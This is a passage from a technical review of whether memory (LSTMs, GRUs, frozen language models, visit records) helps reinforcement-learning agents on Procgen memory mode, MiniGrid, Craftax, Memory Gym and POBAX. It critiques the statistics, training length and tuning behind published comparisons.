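| CaveFlyer | Dead ends left in | Caves already searched | 2 and 13.4 | 2.5 and 43.1 |
| Dodgeball | Cropped view | Where the exit platform is | 1.5 and 19 | 1.5 and 32.1 |
| Heist | Cropped view | Where the locks and keys are | 2 and 10 | 1.2 and 10 |
| Jumper | Dead ends left in | Routes that failed | 1 and 10 | 1.2 and 10 |
| Maze | Cropped view | Corridors already searched | 4 and 10 | 2.7 and 10 |
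| Miner | Cropped view | Where the diamonds and the exit are | 1.5 and 20 | 1.3 and 46 |

In Maze, the blind policy finds the cheese in about 27% of memory-mode levels, compared with 40% of hard-mode levels. Memory-mode mazes are larger, so the policy is less likely to find the cheese by chance, although the two figures come from different agents and training runs.

In CaveFlyer, the highest achievable score more than triples, from 13.4 to 43.1 points. Most of the reward in a standard level comes from reaching the goal, and the rest comes from shooting targets. If the goal is worth the same in memory mode, it can contribute at most 13.4 points, so the targets must supply at least 29.7. An agent could then improve its score a lot by shooting the targets it passes, without getting better at navigating the caves.

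A drop in score from hard mode to memory mode is not evidence that the agent needs memory, because the levels differ in size and contents as well as in what the agent can see. A cleaner test would crop the view and leave the levels unchanged.

Cobbe and colleagues say that six games have a memory mode but name seven: the six in the table and CoinRun. Paischer and colleagues, who used the mode, list only the six. CoinRun is also the only one of the seven for which the Procgen paper describes no change beyond a larger world. Its inclusion is therefore probably a mistake. CoinRun and CaveFlyer are the first two games in the paper's list for testing exploration, so CoinRun may have been copied from there.

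### What forgetting costs

Hiding part of a level doesn't by itself make memory valuable. Suppose a room has four side chambers, one of which holds the goal, and visiting a chamber takes ten steps. An agent without memory picks a chamber at random each time, so it has a one in four chance of success on each visit and needs four visits on average, or 40 steps. An agent with memory never searches the same chamber twice. It is equally likely to find the goal on its first, second, third or fourth visit, so it needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 visits on average, or 25 steps.

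This difference hardly matters if an episode can last 500 steps. The agent without memory has time for 50 visits, and the chance that all of them fail is (3/4)^50, or less than one in a million. Discounting adds little to the difference. With a discount factor of 0.999, the goal keeps on average 96.1% of its value for the agent without memory and 97.5% for the agent with it. Memory becomes important only in short episodes. With 50 steps, the agent without memory finds the goal 76% of the time, while the agent with memory always does.

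This result requires the agent to choose randomly. A feedforward agent that always took its most probable action would enter the same chamber every time and succeed in only a quarter of levels.

Forgetting reduces an agent's reward much more when a mistake can't be undone. In memory-mode Maze, a wrong turn only wastes time. In Memento, a task from the NetHack-based suite MiniHack, the agent sees a cue, then walks down a corridor to a fork. In the four-path version, the right path gives a reward of 1, and each of the others ends the episode with a reward of −1. An agent that remembers the cue gets 1, while one that has forgotten it can expect −0.5.

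A feedforward agent can quickly run out of time in a long corridor, however, because it can't remember which way it was going. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a straight corridor, with the goal at one of the two ends, each 20 cells away. The agent sees only a small patch and, for simplicity, every frame between the ends looks the same. With memory, the agent walks to one end and, if the goal isn't there, walks to the other. The search takes either 20 or 60 steps, or 40 on average.

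A feedforward agent has to use the same probabilities at every cell between the ends. If it steps left or right with equal probability, it takes 3L² steps on average, where L is the distance from the middle to each end. For L = 20, this is 1,200 steps, and the agent finds the goal within 500 steps about 38% of the time. Always going right succeeds in half of the levels, but in the other half the agent gets stuck at the wrong end. If it steps away and loses sight of the end wall, it turns back because it sees the same frame as it did on the way there.

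In the four-chamber room, memory saves less than half of the search time, as it would with any number of chambers. In the corridor, the saving grows with length, because doubling L doubles the search time with memory but quadruples it for the agent that wanders at random.

Sometimes the current frame shows where the agent has been. If the player's sprite faces the way it last moved, a feedforward agent can keep walking in that direction. In Miner, the robot digs through dirt, so an open tunnel can mark a route it has already taken, as long as the tunnel is within the visible patch.

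An agent in Maze may need to remember little more than its last move to find the cheese. The mazes are generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins only unconnected regions, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. An agent that keeps following the wall on one side will therefore visit every cell and cross each link between neighbouring cells at most twice. A maze of 200 cells has 199 links, so this method finds the cheese within 398 moves. It requires only the current view and the direction of the last step, and two successive frames usually show that direction.

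An agent that chose each move at random would be far slower. In a maze without loops, its average travel time between two cells, taken over both directions, equals the number of links times the distance between the cells. For cells 40 steps apart in the same maze, this is 199 × 40 = 7,960 steps. A trained feedforward agent should do much better because it can see and avoid nearby dead ends, but it can't tell whether it has just left a long side branch or is about to enter it.

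A stack of two frames could provide much of the benefit of memory in Maze if memory mode keeps the standard generator, as its description implies. Heist and Dodgeball require longer memory, because an agent may pass a blue lock in Heist long before it finds the blue key, or see the exit platform in Dodgeball long before it hits the last enemy.

### HELM, a frozen language model as memory

Training an LSTM to store useful facts is difficult, so Paischer and colleagues built HELM (History comprEssion via Language Models), an agent whose memory needs no training. It passes the episode's history through a language model already trained to predict text. They argue that language evolved to compress experience into abstractions, so a language model should be good at summarizing a sequence of events.

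The language model is TransformerXL, with 257 million parameters, trained on the WikiText-103 collection of text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. To give the model a game frame, HELM converts the frame to greyscale and multiplies its pixel values by a fixed random matrix P, which produces a list of the same length as an embedding. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so similar frames produce similar lists.

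HELM then replaces the projected frame with a weighted average of the model's own token embeddings:

x_t = Σ over i of w_i · e_i, where w_i = exp(β e_i · P o_t) / Σ over j of exp(β e_j · P o_t)

Here o_t is the grey frame, e_i is the embedding of token i, and β determines how strongly the average is weighted towards the best match. With only two tokens, whose match scores are 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 10. The averaging keeps the input within the range of values used in the model's training on text. Paischer and colleagues chose β = 1 for five of the games and β = 100 for Heist.

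TransformerXL stores its activations from earlier steps in a register, which here covers 512 steps including the current one. Its output h_t summarizes this stretch of play. A convolutional network processes the current frame in colour. A small network with one hidden layer receives both outputs and chooses the action. PPO trains only the convolutional network and this small network, while everything that handles the history stays frozen.

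This design avoids several of the problems with training an LSTM. The program computes the summary h_t once during play and stores it with the frame. Because the language model never changes, the stored h_t stays valid. No gradient passes back through time, and PPO can treat each step as a separate example, as it does for a feedforward agent. But HELM can't learn what to store. If h_t loses a detail that matters in Heist, such as the position of a lock, training can't recover it.

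Freezing the conversion also seems to help. In memory-mode Maze, Paischer and colleagues replaced the random projection and token matching with a trainable layer and tried three learning rates. HELM did significantly better than the best of these versions.

### HELM compared with LSTM and feedforward agents

Paischer and colleagues compared HELM with an LSTM agent and with a feedforward agent that differed from the LSTM agent only in lacking the LSTM. All three trained with PPO for 25 million steps on the full range of memory-mode levels, with ten seeds per game. The comparison used scores from the last 100 episodes of training. Because the agents trained on the full range of levels, memorizing levels could hardly have affected the results.

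The table shows the outcome of each comparison. The test ranks the two agents' runs by score and checks whether one agent's runs tend to rank higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large in the stated direction if the two agents were equally good.

| Game | HELM and the LSTM agent | HELM and the feedforward agent |
|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | HELM higher (p = 0.03) | HELM higher (p = 0.016) |
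| Dodgeball | No significant gain reported | Feedforward higher (p = 0.00065) |
| Heist | HELM higher (p = 0.00024) | HELM higher (p = 0.0054) |
| Jumper | HELM higher (p = 0.001) | No significant gain reported |
| Maze | HELM higher, not significant (p = 0.052) | HELM higher (p = 0.00062) |
| Miner | HELM higher (p = 0.0002) | HELM higher (p = 0.00038) |

HELM did significantly better than each of the other agents in four of the six games, though which four depended on the agent. On average across all six games, it significantly outperformed the LSTM agent (p = 0.022), but its advantage over the feedforward agent was not quite significant (p = 0.058). These p-values indicate how consistent the differences were but don't measure their size, and the individual scores appear only in charts.

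With twelve comparisons, one or two can seem significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.004. At that threshold, both CaveFlyer results are no longer significant, and neither is HELM's advantage over the feedforward agent in Heist. Miner is the only game in which HELM's advantage over both agents remains significant.

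HELM also had more chances to find good settings. The ranges Paischer and colleagues searched imply 108 combinations for HELM, 36 for the feedforward agent and at most 18 for the LSTM agent. The highest learning rate they tried for the LSTM agent was 0.0001. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.00025 for a network with equally wide convolutional layers, although they collected more data for each update, which usually allows a higher rate. A low learning rate may have kept the LSTM agent from catching up in such a short run.

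The biggest limitation is probably the short training. These agents trained for 25 million steps, an eighth of the usual 200 million for hard levels, even though Cobbe and colleagues describe the memory versions as dramatically more difficult.

The agents were compared early in learning, as their scores show. In Jumper and Heist, both the LSTM agent and the feedforward agent had negative normalized returns, meaning they did worse than an agent that couldn't see the game. The feedforward agent also scored below zero in CaveFlyer. In Jumper, the blind agent averaged 1.2 out of 10, so the other two reached the carrot in fewer than 12% of levels. Paischer and colleagues suggest that varied backgrounds misled the agents and that longer training might have corrected this. An agent that hasn't yet learned to ignore the background is unlikely to benefit much from remembering dead ends.

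Unstable training also affected the results. The LSTM agent was unstable in Jumper, Heist and CaveFlyer. The feedforward agent was more stable in Jumper but similarly unstable in Heist and CaveFlyer, so the LSTM can't have been the only cause.

A second set of runs used phasic policy gradient (PPG), a successor to PPO that updates the policy and the value estimate in separate phases. The LSTM and feedforward agents became more stable, and HELM no longer had an advantage over them in Heist or Jumper, so its gains in those games with PPO probably came more from stable training than from memory. HELM still did significantly better than both agents in CaveFlyer, Maze and Miner. Scores were generally lower with PPG than with PPO, so these runs also reflect an early stage of learning.

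HELM's advantage over the feedforward agent in Maze and Miner is consistent with a benefit from memory. The cropped view hides corridors and diamonds that the agent has seen before, and the advantage appeared under both training methods. But HELM also processes the current frame with a second, very large network, which could explain some of the advantage. On simpler grid tasks, Paischer and colleagues found that HELM sometimes outscored the feedforward agent even where memory was unnecessary. Emptying the language model's register before every step, in both training and testing, would show how much of the gain in Maze and Miner comes from past frames.

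Paischer and colleagues were also surprised that HELM's average normalized return in memory mode was about the same as that of the LSTM agent Cobbe and colleagues trained in hard mode. They expected the hard-mode agent to do much better because they regarded hard-mode levels as fully observable. The comparison is difficult to interpret because hard-mode CaveFlyer and Jumper are only partially observable, and because the two averages are normalized with different values of Rmin and Rmax. For example, a normalized return of 0.3 in Miner corresponds to a score of 7.1 in hard mode and 14.7 in memory mode.

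### Opposite results in Dodgeball

Dodgeball is the only one of the six games in which the feedforward agent clearly beat HELM, and it also beat the LSTM agent (p = 0.003). The player has to hit every enemy to unlock a platform, then go to it. In a large level with a cropped view, an agent that remembers where the platform is can return directly. Paischer and colleagues report that none of their agents reached that stage. All of them were still learning to shoot nearby enemies and dodge incoming balls, for which the current frame is mostly enough. Memory could do little to help at that point, and the agents with memory had a more complicated input to learn from.

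Irie and colleagues found the opposite. In preliminary tests, they compared feedforward and LSTM agents in four memory-mode games: CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Jumper and Maze. They saw no notable benefit from the LSTM in three of them, but in Dodgeball the LSTM agent scored 12.7 ± 0.6 and the feedforward agent 10.1 ± 0.4. On the scale of Paischer and colleagues, these scores are

(12.7 − 1.5) / (32.1 − 1.5) ≈ 0.37 and (10.1 − 1.5) / (32.1 − 1.5) ≈ 0.28

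The difference is much larger than the stated variation, but both agents are far below the maximum. The scores don't show whether either agent regularly reached the platform, so the LSTM may have helped in some other way. It could have let the agent infer how fast the balls were moving, which a stack of two frames would also do, or keep track of enemies that had just left the patch.

The scores also come from the 500 levels the agents trained on, so the LSTM agent may simply have been better at recognizing them. Cropping the view makes this more likely, because a small patch identifies a level less reliably than a view of the whole level. Scores on unseen levels would show whether this happened.

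The two research groups used different algorithms, discount factors and numbers of training levels, so their results in Dodgeball need not conflict. If Irie and colleagues also trained for longer in these tests, as they did in Chaser, their agents may have reached the point where memory starts to help.

Irie and colleagues cite the HELM experiments as earlier evidence that feedforward and LSTM agents perform similarly in memory mode. This matches their results in CaveFlyer, Jumper and Maze, but the agreement doesn't show that memory is unnecessary in those games. As in hard-mode Jumper, their low discount factor gave the LSTM little incentive to learn to search the largest levels efficiently. If both agents in the HELM experiments did worse than a blind one in Jumper, their similar scores are almost no evidence of what a competent agent would need.

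### A record of visited places in Maze

Agents can reach the goal consistently in memory-mode Maze. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) trained agents with LSTMs there for 100 million steps, with six seeds. They wanted to improve exploration, not to test memory, and did not train a feedforward agent. Their results are still relevant because the change that let agents reach the goal consistently gave them a record of what they had already seen.

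An agent that rarely finds the cheese learns slowly. An algorithm called E3B adds a bonus for seeing something unfamiliar during the episode:

b = ψᵀ C⁻¹ ψ

Here ψ is a short numerical description of the new frame, and C is a matrix that accumulates the descriptions of the frames seen so far. In the simplest case, where every place has its own entry in ψ, C records the number of visits to each place, and the bonus is one divided by that number. A place visited four times then gets a quarter of the bonus of a place visited once.

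The size of the bonus depends on C, which an ordinary E3B agent doesn't observe, so the same frame can bring a large bonus early in an episode and a small one later. The LSTM could in principle learn to track C. Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead gave the agent C as an extra input, a method they call SOFE. With the same bonus, agents consistently reached the cheese with SOFE but not without it.

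Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more predictable bonus, which is easier to learn from. But C is also a form of memory, since it summarizes everything the agent has seen in the episode. An agent that can read C can tell an explored corridor from a new one even if its LSTM has learned nothing useful. If that explains the improvement, then knowing where it has been does help an agent in memory-mode Maze, but an LSTM trained in the usual way doesn't learn to keep track of this.

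Longer training alone can't explain the result. The agents without SOFE also trained for 100 million steps, four times as many as the agents in the HELM experiments, and had an LSTM and the same exploration bonus, but they did not reach the cheese consistently.

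## Recurrent and feedforward agents on other generated suites

The results from Procgen's memory mode don't show whether memory helps little there or the agents trained too briefly to benefit from it. Three studies compared agents with and without memory on other suites with generated levels, training both kinds with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. Paischer and colleagues also tested their agents in a maze game and in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. Irie and colleagues included a feedforward agent on one DMLab task. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents with and without a GRU in a large survival game.

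| Task | Training steps | Runs per agent | Feedforward agent | Recurrent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomMaze | 2 million | 30 | 0.16 ± 0.035 | 0.05 ± 0.06 |
| MiniGrid, five tasks | 500,000 | 30 | Can solve them | Consistently lower |
| MiniGrid, KeyCorridor | 500,000 | 30 | Low return | Significantly below HELM |
| DMLab, keys and doors | 100 million | 3 | 26.6 ± 1.1 | 26.1 ± 0.4 |
| Craftax | 1 million | 10 | Similar | Similar |
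| Craftax | 1 billion | 10 | Masters most basic achievements | Also gets further into the intermediate ones |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for RandomMaze and standard deviations between runs for DMLab. Craftax is the only one of these suites in which an ordinary recurrent agent clearly did better.

### Mazes and puzzles with little to remember

RandomMaze, a different game from Cobbe and colleagues' RandomMazes, places the agent at a random spot in a grid 5 to 25 cells a side. The agent sees the 9 × 9 cells around it. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 at every step. Bumping into a wall gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode.

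HELM, which uses a frozen language model as its memory, scored highest at 0.185 ± 0.04, significantly above the LSTM agent (p = 0.0001). Paischer and colleagues credit HELM's lead over the feedforward agent to its summary of the past. That lead is only 0.025 and the two agents' intervals overlap, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.

The scores probably depend more on avoiding walls than on remembering corridors. Reaching the goal instead of hitting a wall adds 2 points to an episode's score, while avoiding 20 wasted steps adds only 0.2. If every episode lasted 20 steps and ended at either the goal or a wall, the feedforward agent's score of 0.16 would mean that it reaches the goal in 68% of episodes, and the LSTM agent's 0.05 would mean about 63%. With 50-step episodes, the figures would be 83% and about 78%. In both cases, the agents still hit walls often, although the current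 frame shows every wall next to them.

The goal is also always in the lower right corner. An agent can learn this during training, so it doesn't have to remember where it saw the goal. As with Jumper's compass, memory could still help it avoid dead ends it has already tried.

In MiniGrid, the agent sees up to 7 × 7 cells, depending on which way it faces. Paischer and colleagues chose six tasks that hide part of the grid, and were surprised to find that a feedforward agent could solve five of them. Four of the six have grids of only 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 cells, smaller than the view, so the agent can often turn around to see what it has missed. Some of the agent's past actions also leave visible changes in the grid. For example, a door that the agent has opened stays open, so the agent can look at it instead of remembering.

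Even a task with a required order may not need memory. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one in the opposite direction. It may be unable to see the red door while facing the blue one. A feedforward agent could still learn a route that always goes to the red door before the blue one, so that its position usually indicates which door to open next.

KeyCorridor was the exception, a task in which the agent must fetch a key from behind a closed door, return to unlock another door and pick up an object behind it. The feedforward agent solved the task in a few runs, but its overall return stayed low. HELM solved it much more consistently than the LSTM agent (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷).

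Paischer and colleagues also trained a gated transformer on KeyCorridor. A transformer reads a window of stored inputs instead of updating a single state at each step. It made no significant progress in 500,000 steps, which they attribute partly to the small amount of training. Memory does help on KeyCorridor, but a researcher who compared the feedforward agent only with an LSTM or this transformer could easily have concluded the opposite.

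A restricted view is therefore poor evidence that a task needs memory. *POPGym* raises a similar concern about the older and more widely used Procgen games, most of which it judges to be fully or nearly fully observable.

The DMLab comparison uses a keys-and-doors puzzle, the mostly reactive task mentioned earlier, so equal scores are expected. However, these agents scored far below the best known result. Irie and colleagues trained them for 400 million frames, counting four frames per action, and cite earlier IMPALA agents that scored 28.0 after 1 billion frames and 54.6 after 10 billion. Equal scores at 26 therefore don't show whether memory helps an agent that has learned the second half of the task. Irie and colleagues report no feedforward scores for the two DMLab memory tasks, where a difference would be more likely.

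### Craftax after a million and a billion steps

Craftax extends Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights. Each episode generates a new world. Matthews and colleagues first rewrote Crafter so that both the game and the training run on a GPU. In this version, Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent reached about 90% of the maximum reward after 1 billion steps, which took less than an hour.

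That agent appears to have had no memory, because Matthews and colleagues give their recurrent agent a separate name, PPO-RNN. If so, memory can add at most about 10% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic. An agent can evidently earn most of the reward by responding to what it sees, even though most of the world is off screen at any moment and enemies can wander out of view.

The full Craftax is much harder. It has nine floors connected by ladders, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements worth a total reward of 226. The effects of its coloured potions change from episode to episode, so a player has to discover them by trial and error. The agents in the comparison received a list of numbers describing the visible area and the player's condition, so they didn't have to learn to interpret images, as agents in Procgen do.

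After 1 million steps, the feedforward and recurrent agents had similar scores. Both made progress only on the most basic achievements and rarely entered the dungeon below the surface. After 1 billion steps, both had mastered most of the basic achievements, but Matthews and colleagues found that the recurrent agent completed more of the intermediate ones. It also entered the dungeon significantly more often, which they identify as the main reason for its higher return. They show the returns only in charts.

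The length of training therefore changed the result. Memory made little difference until the agents were competent enough to reach places where it helped. The comparisons in RandomMaze and MiniGrid lasted 2 million and 500,000 steps, so they may have ended too early for a similar difference to appear. More training doesn't always widen the gap, though. When Matthews and colleagues continued training to 10 billion steps, performance barely improved.

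A single achievement can also be misleading. The recurrent agent became worse at defeating zombies and ended up below all the other agents on that achievement. But zombies live only on the surface, and the recurrent agent was spending more time underground, where the rewards are larger.

The GRU also helped more than the exploration bonuses did. Matthews and colleagues added three kinds of bonus to the feedforward agent. None raised its return, and E3B significantly lowered it. E3B is the bonus for unfamiliar frames that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used in Maze.

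The experiment doesn't show what the recurrent agent remembered. The agent has to find a ladder on the surface to enter the dungeon, and remembering which areas it has searched would help with this more than knowing the effects of potions. The GRU may also have improved the agent's play in ways other than memory, since no control had a network of the same size without access to the past.

Later work on Craftax often uses agents with memory but doesn't measure how much the memory helps. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports 69.66% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic after 1 million steps, above the human score of 65.0%. It starts with a policy that combines convolutional and recurrent layers and adds a world model, a network that learns to predict how the game will respond. On the full game, the world model in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*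 (2026) reached 7.09% after 1 million steps.

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) trains a PPO agent with a gated transformer on Craftax for about 2 billion steps, roughly 4,000 times as many as the similar network in KeyCorridor had. Its main comparisons concern the choice of training tasks, so they don't isolate the contribution of memory.

Much of Craftax's reward was out of reach for the agents of 2024. In *GlyphBench* (2026), which presents games to language models as text, a model called Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in 2,304 steps. Matthews and colleagues' agents made no progress on the two hardest categories of achievement, so their comparison measures the benefit of memory only in the early part of the game. The benefit could be larger or smaller on the lower floors.

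### Memory Gym's tasks

Pleines and colleagues designed Memory Gym so that agents would have to use their memory often. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) describes Memory Gym's three original tasks. In each task, the agent needs information it can't recover by looking again.

In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a series of commands, shown as arrows, and later has to carry them out in the same order. If there are ten commands, each with four equally likely directions, an agent that has forgotten them all has about a one in a million chance of guessing the whole series (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). Stacking four frames doesn't help once the last arrow has left the stack.

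Mystery Path has an invisible path, and an agent that steps off it must start again. Suppose the path has ten turns, with two equally plausible directions at each. An agent that remembers its mistakes makes at most one per turn and an average of five in total, so it needs about six attempts. A feedforward agent that guesses at random has to guess correctly ten times in a row, which takes 1,024 attempts on average. A frame stack still includes the last mistake just after the restart, but no longer includes it by the time the agent gets back to a distant turn.

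Forgetting is much more harmful in Mystery Path than in memory-mode Maze, where an agent that takes a wrong turn can walk back and try again. In Mystery Path, one mistake erases all progress, so the number of attempts an agent needs without memory doubles with each additional turn.

In Searing Spotlights, the agent has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding moving spotlights. The lights dim after six steps and hide the agent's position, so the agent has to infer it from its starting position and all the actions it has taken since. A recurrent network needs its previous action as an input to do this, because actions are sampled from the policy and the network otherwise has no record of which one was taken. Tao and colleagues provide this input to all the agents with memory in their own suite.

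*Memory Gym* (2023) turns the three tasks into endless versions. In Endless Mortar Mayhem, for example, the list of commands keeps growing and eventually covers more frames than a frame stack can hold, so a longer stack can only postpone failure. The growing list also avoids a problem with short memory tasks, where several agents may reach the maximum score and so can't be ranked.

These designs require memory, but a low score can still have several causes. A recurrent agent may fail Searing Spotlights because it has lost track of its position or because it hasn't learned to dodge the spotlights. Giving another agent the missing information can help distinguish these explanations.

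### How POBAX checks that memory can help

Tao and colleagues use such a test in POBAX, their suite of partially observable tasks. For each task, they compare the score of a feedforward PPO agent that sees the normal, incomplete observation with a ceiling, which is usually the score of an agent that receives more of the hidden state. If the ceiling is clearly higher, the task is memory improvable, and they then measure how much of the gap an agent with memory can close.

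T-Maze is the simplest example. At the start of a corridor, the agent learns whether the reward at the far end is up or down. At the junction, it receives 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. The agent used for the ceiling sees the cue throughout the corridor. Ignoring discounting, the best possible scores are 4 with the cue and (4 − 0.1) / 2 = 1.95 without it. The value of memory, M, is therefore 2.05. Stacking four frames does not help in a ten-step corridor, because the cue has left the stack by the time the agent reaches the junction.

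The floor and ceiling are useful only if both agents train properly. Tao and colleagues found that the number of games running in parallel and the width of the network could change scores considerably. In a generated maze, agents generally learned better with 256 parallel copies of the game than with 64, for the same total number of steps. In a simulated walking task with hidden positions, wider networks did better, although the gains shrank as the width increased. They therefore keep both settings the same for all agents in a task.

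They tune other settings separately for each agent. For most agents in T-Maze and two versions of RockSample, a task about inspecting and collecting rocks, they try four learning rates and six values of a setting used to estimate returns, with five runs for each of the 24 combinations. They choose the combination with the highest score over the whole of training and repeat it with 30 new runs.

This search shows why shared default settings can be unfair. The best learning rate for the recurrent agent was ten times the best rate for the feedforward agent in T-Maze, but one tenth of it in the smaller version of RockSample. Using one rate for both agents would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage in each task.

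Tuning may also explain a disagreement over Battleship. According to Tao and colleagues, the results in *POPGym* imply that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship, while in POBAX the agents with memory beat the feedforward agent. They attribute such discrepancies to differences in testing and to the use of PPO's default settings in earlier work. They don't rerun the *POPGym* experiment with tuned settings, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

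POBAX includes mazes, simulated robots, Battleship and a version of Crafter. Tao and colleagues tested three agents with memory: a recurrent PPO agent, a variant with an extra training objective designed for partial observability, and a transformer. All three scored between the floor and the ceiling on every task. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of agents with and without memory, because the ceiling shows that having the missing information improves scores.

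Tao and colleagues left out one maze because it was too difficult for all three agents. The suite therefore favours tasks that current methods can at least partly learn, and success on it doesn't mean those methods can handle every task that requires memory.

To make Crafter meet their standard, Tao and colleagues cropped the player's inventory and condition out of the image, so that the agent had to remember what it was carrying. The PPO agent's high score in Craftax-Classic suggests that this was necessary because memory adds little to the normal display. In Procgen, hiding Plunder's timer would likewise make memory more useful without changing the levels.

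Some of the ceilings fit the definition imperfectly. In Crafter, the ceiling agent is a transformer that sees the inventory, while the floor agent is a feedforward network that doesn't. Part of the gap may therefore come from the transformer itself or from its memory of things other than the inventory. In RockSample, the ceiling agent is recurrent even though its observation already lists the latest reading from each rock. Tao and colleagues chose it because it learned better than a feedforward network.

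### What the same test would require on Procgen

A similar test on Procgen would need an agent whose observation includes everything useful it could have remembered, and nothing more. The added inputs would be the player's velocity in CoinRun, the time since the player last collected a star in Chaser, and a map of the cells seen so far in memory-mode Maze. The agent used for the floor could have the same extra inputs set to zero, so that both networks were the same size.

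Using an agent that sees the full level as the upper bound would overestimate how much memory can help. In the earlier example of a room with four side chambers, an agent needs on average 40 steps to find the goal without memory, 25 with memory, and only 10 if it can see the goal. Seeing the goal saves 30 steps, but memory can save only 15.

The original CoinRun experiments lacked only the floor for this test, since the agent with painted velocity squares could serve as the ceiling. Procgen's paint_vel_info option makes the full comparison possible with little new code in the games that support it.

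Training on unlimited levels would keep memorized levels from distorting the results. Standard Maze and Heist, where memory should barely help, could serve as controls.

A gap between floor and ceiling would show that the extra information helps. A missing gap would be harder to interpret because, as Tao and colleagues point out, the hidden information may be unimportant or another problem, such as poor settings, may be holding both agents back. For example, two agents that can't yet dodge balls in Dodgeball might score the same even if one of them has a map to the exit.

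The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Suppose researchers tested four agents on all sixteen games: one with a single frame, one with a frame stack, one with an LSTM and one with the added information. If they ran each of 24 combinations of settings five times and then did 30 final runs, they would need 150 training runs per agent on each game, or 9,600 in total. At the three GPU hours that Cobbe and colleagues give for an easy game, these would take 28,800 hours, or more than three years on one GPU. Hard mode would take eight times as long, and the LSTM would add to both totals.

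Testing only CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper, with Maze as a control, would reduce the easy-mode total to 7,200 hours, or 300 days on one GPU. A faster game can also shorten training. In Craftax, Matthews and colleagues complete a run of 1 billion steps in about an hour on one GPU, though with symbolic observations instead of images.

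## Whether the levels demand inference during the episode

Agents with and without memory score about the same on standard Procgen levels, but this does not prove that the levels never require an agent to infer anything during play. M, the value of memory, may not be zero even when the scores are equal, and if it is zero, there may still be something to infer.

### Three readings of equal scores

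By the earlier formula, equal scores can mean either that memory doesn't help or that poor training lowers the recurrent agent's score by about as much as memory could raise it. The first step therefore requires separate evidence that the recurrent agent was well trained.

The second step fails if the score doesn't depend on what the agent has worked out. Maze gives a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, whether the mouse takes 30 steps or 300. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) recorded people playing Maze and kept only the successful runs. Players who saw the whole maze averaged 28.6 steps, and those who saw only the area next to the mouse averaged 51.6. Every run kept earned the same reward, although the second group had to discover the layout as they played. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, the reward keeps 97.2% of its value after 28.6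 steps and 95.0% after 51.6.

In most games, recurrence most likely shows no benefit on standard levels because memory helps little there. The reasons for thinking so come from the games' rules and displays rather than the scores. CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper are the most likely exceptions, since for each game at least one comparison found that recurrence helped. Other comparisons may have found no benefit in these three games because their LSTMs were poorly trained.

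In memory mode, failed training is the better explanation. Remembering what is hidden in the levels would help, yet some recurrent and feedforward agents scored lower than a blind one. In Maze, agents reached the cheese consistently once they were given a record of what they had seen, which their LSTMs had apparently not learned to keep. The Maze score may also be too insensitive to show the full benefit of memory, because an agent that searches the same corridor twice loses no reward if it still finds the cheese in time.

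### Extra computation on a visible frame

A recurrent agent could score higher than a feedforward one even on levels with no hidden information, because it carries the results of its earlier computation forward. It can therefore work on a problem over several steps, while a feedforward network has to solve it within one.

Suppose a single pass through a network can trace a route through 10 cells of a maze, and the cheese is 40 cells away. A recurrent agent could trace the first 10 cells in one frame, store the result and continue from there in the next. After four frames it would have the whole route. A feedforward agent would start again in every frame and never get past 10 cells. Both agents see the whole maze in every frame, so the recurrent agent's advantage comes from spreading its computation over several frames.

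Comparing four agents would separate the effects:

| Agent | Information from past frames | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | No | No |
| Recurrent, state cleared before every step | No | One more layer |
| Recurrent, state cleared before every step, each frame processed five times | No | Five passes through the recurrent layer |
| Ordinary recurrent | Yes | Spread over the episode |

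If the third agent performed as well as the ordinary recurrent agent, extra computation would be enough to explain the gain. If it performed worse, past frames would probably be contributing, although the ordinary agent can also spread its computation over many more than five steps.

In a simpler comparison on standard Maze, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained PPO agents with and without a GRU on 200 easy levels, with ten runs each. The GRU raised the average score on training levels from 9.1 ± 0.2 to 9.5 ± 0.2 but slightly lowered the score on unseen levels, from 5.6 ± 0.1 to 5.4 ± 0.3. Each frame shows everything relevant about the maze, so the training gain must come from something other than remembering hidden information, such as extra computation or better memorization of the levels. Memorization fits better, because the gain did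 not carry over to new mazes.

The two test scores are also too low for their similarity to mean much. On the normalized scale they are 0.08 and 0.12, barely above the score of a blind agent. Neither agent had learned to read an unfamiliar maze.

### Recall, task inference and a changed Plunder

In memory-mode Maze, the agent sees only a cropped view, so it has to remember the parts of the layout it has seen. It doesn't have to infer the task, because in every level walls block the mouse and reaching the cheese ends the episode. An agent could therefore excel at this mode without being able to learn a new rule during an episode.

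Plunder would require task inference if a researcher covered the corner of the screen that shows which ships to attack. In a hypothetical version with red and blue ships, either colour would be equally likely to be the enemy, and the choice would stay fixed for the level. A PPO agent does not normally receive its reward as an input, so its main clue to the enemy colour would be the timer penalty for hitting a friendly ship.

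One hit settles the question. Before it, the probability that red is friendly is ½. If the agent hits a red ship and the timer drops sharply, Bayes' rule gives

P(red friendly | large drop) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

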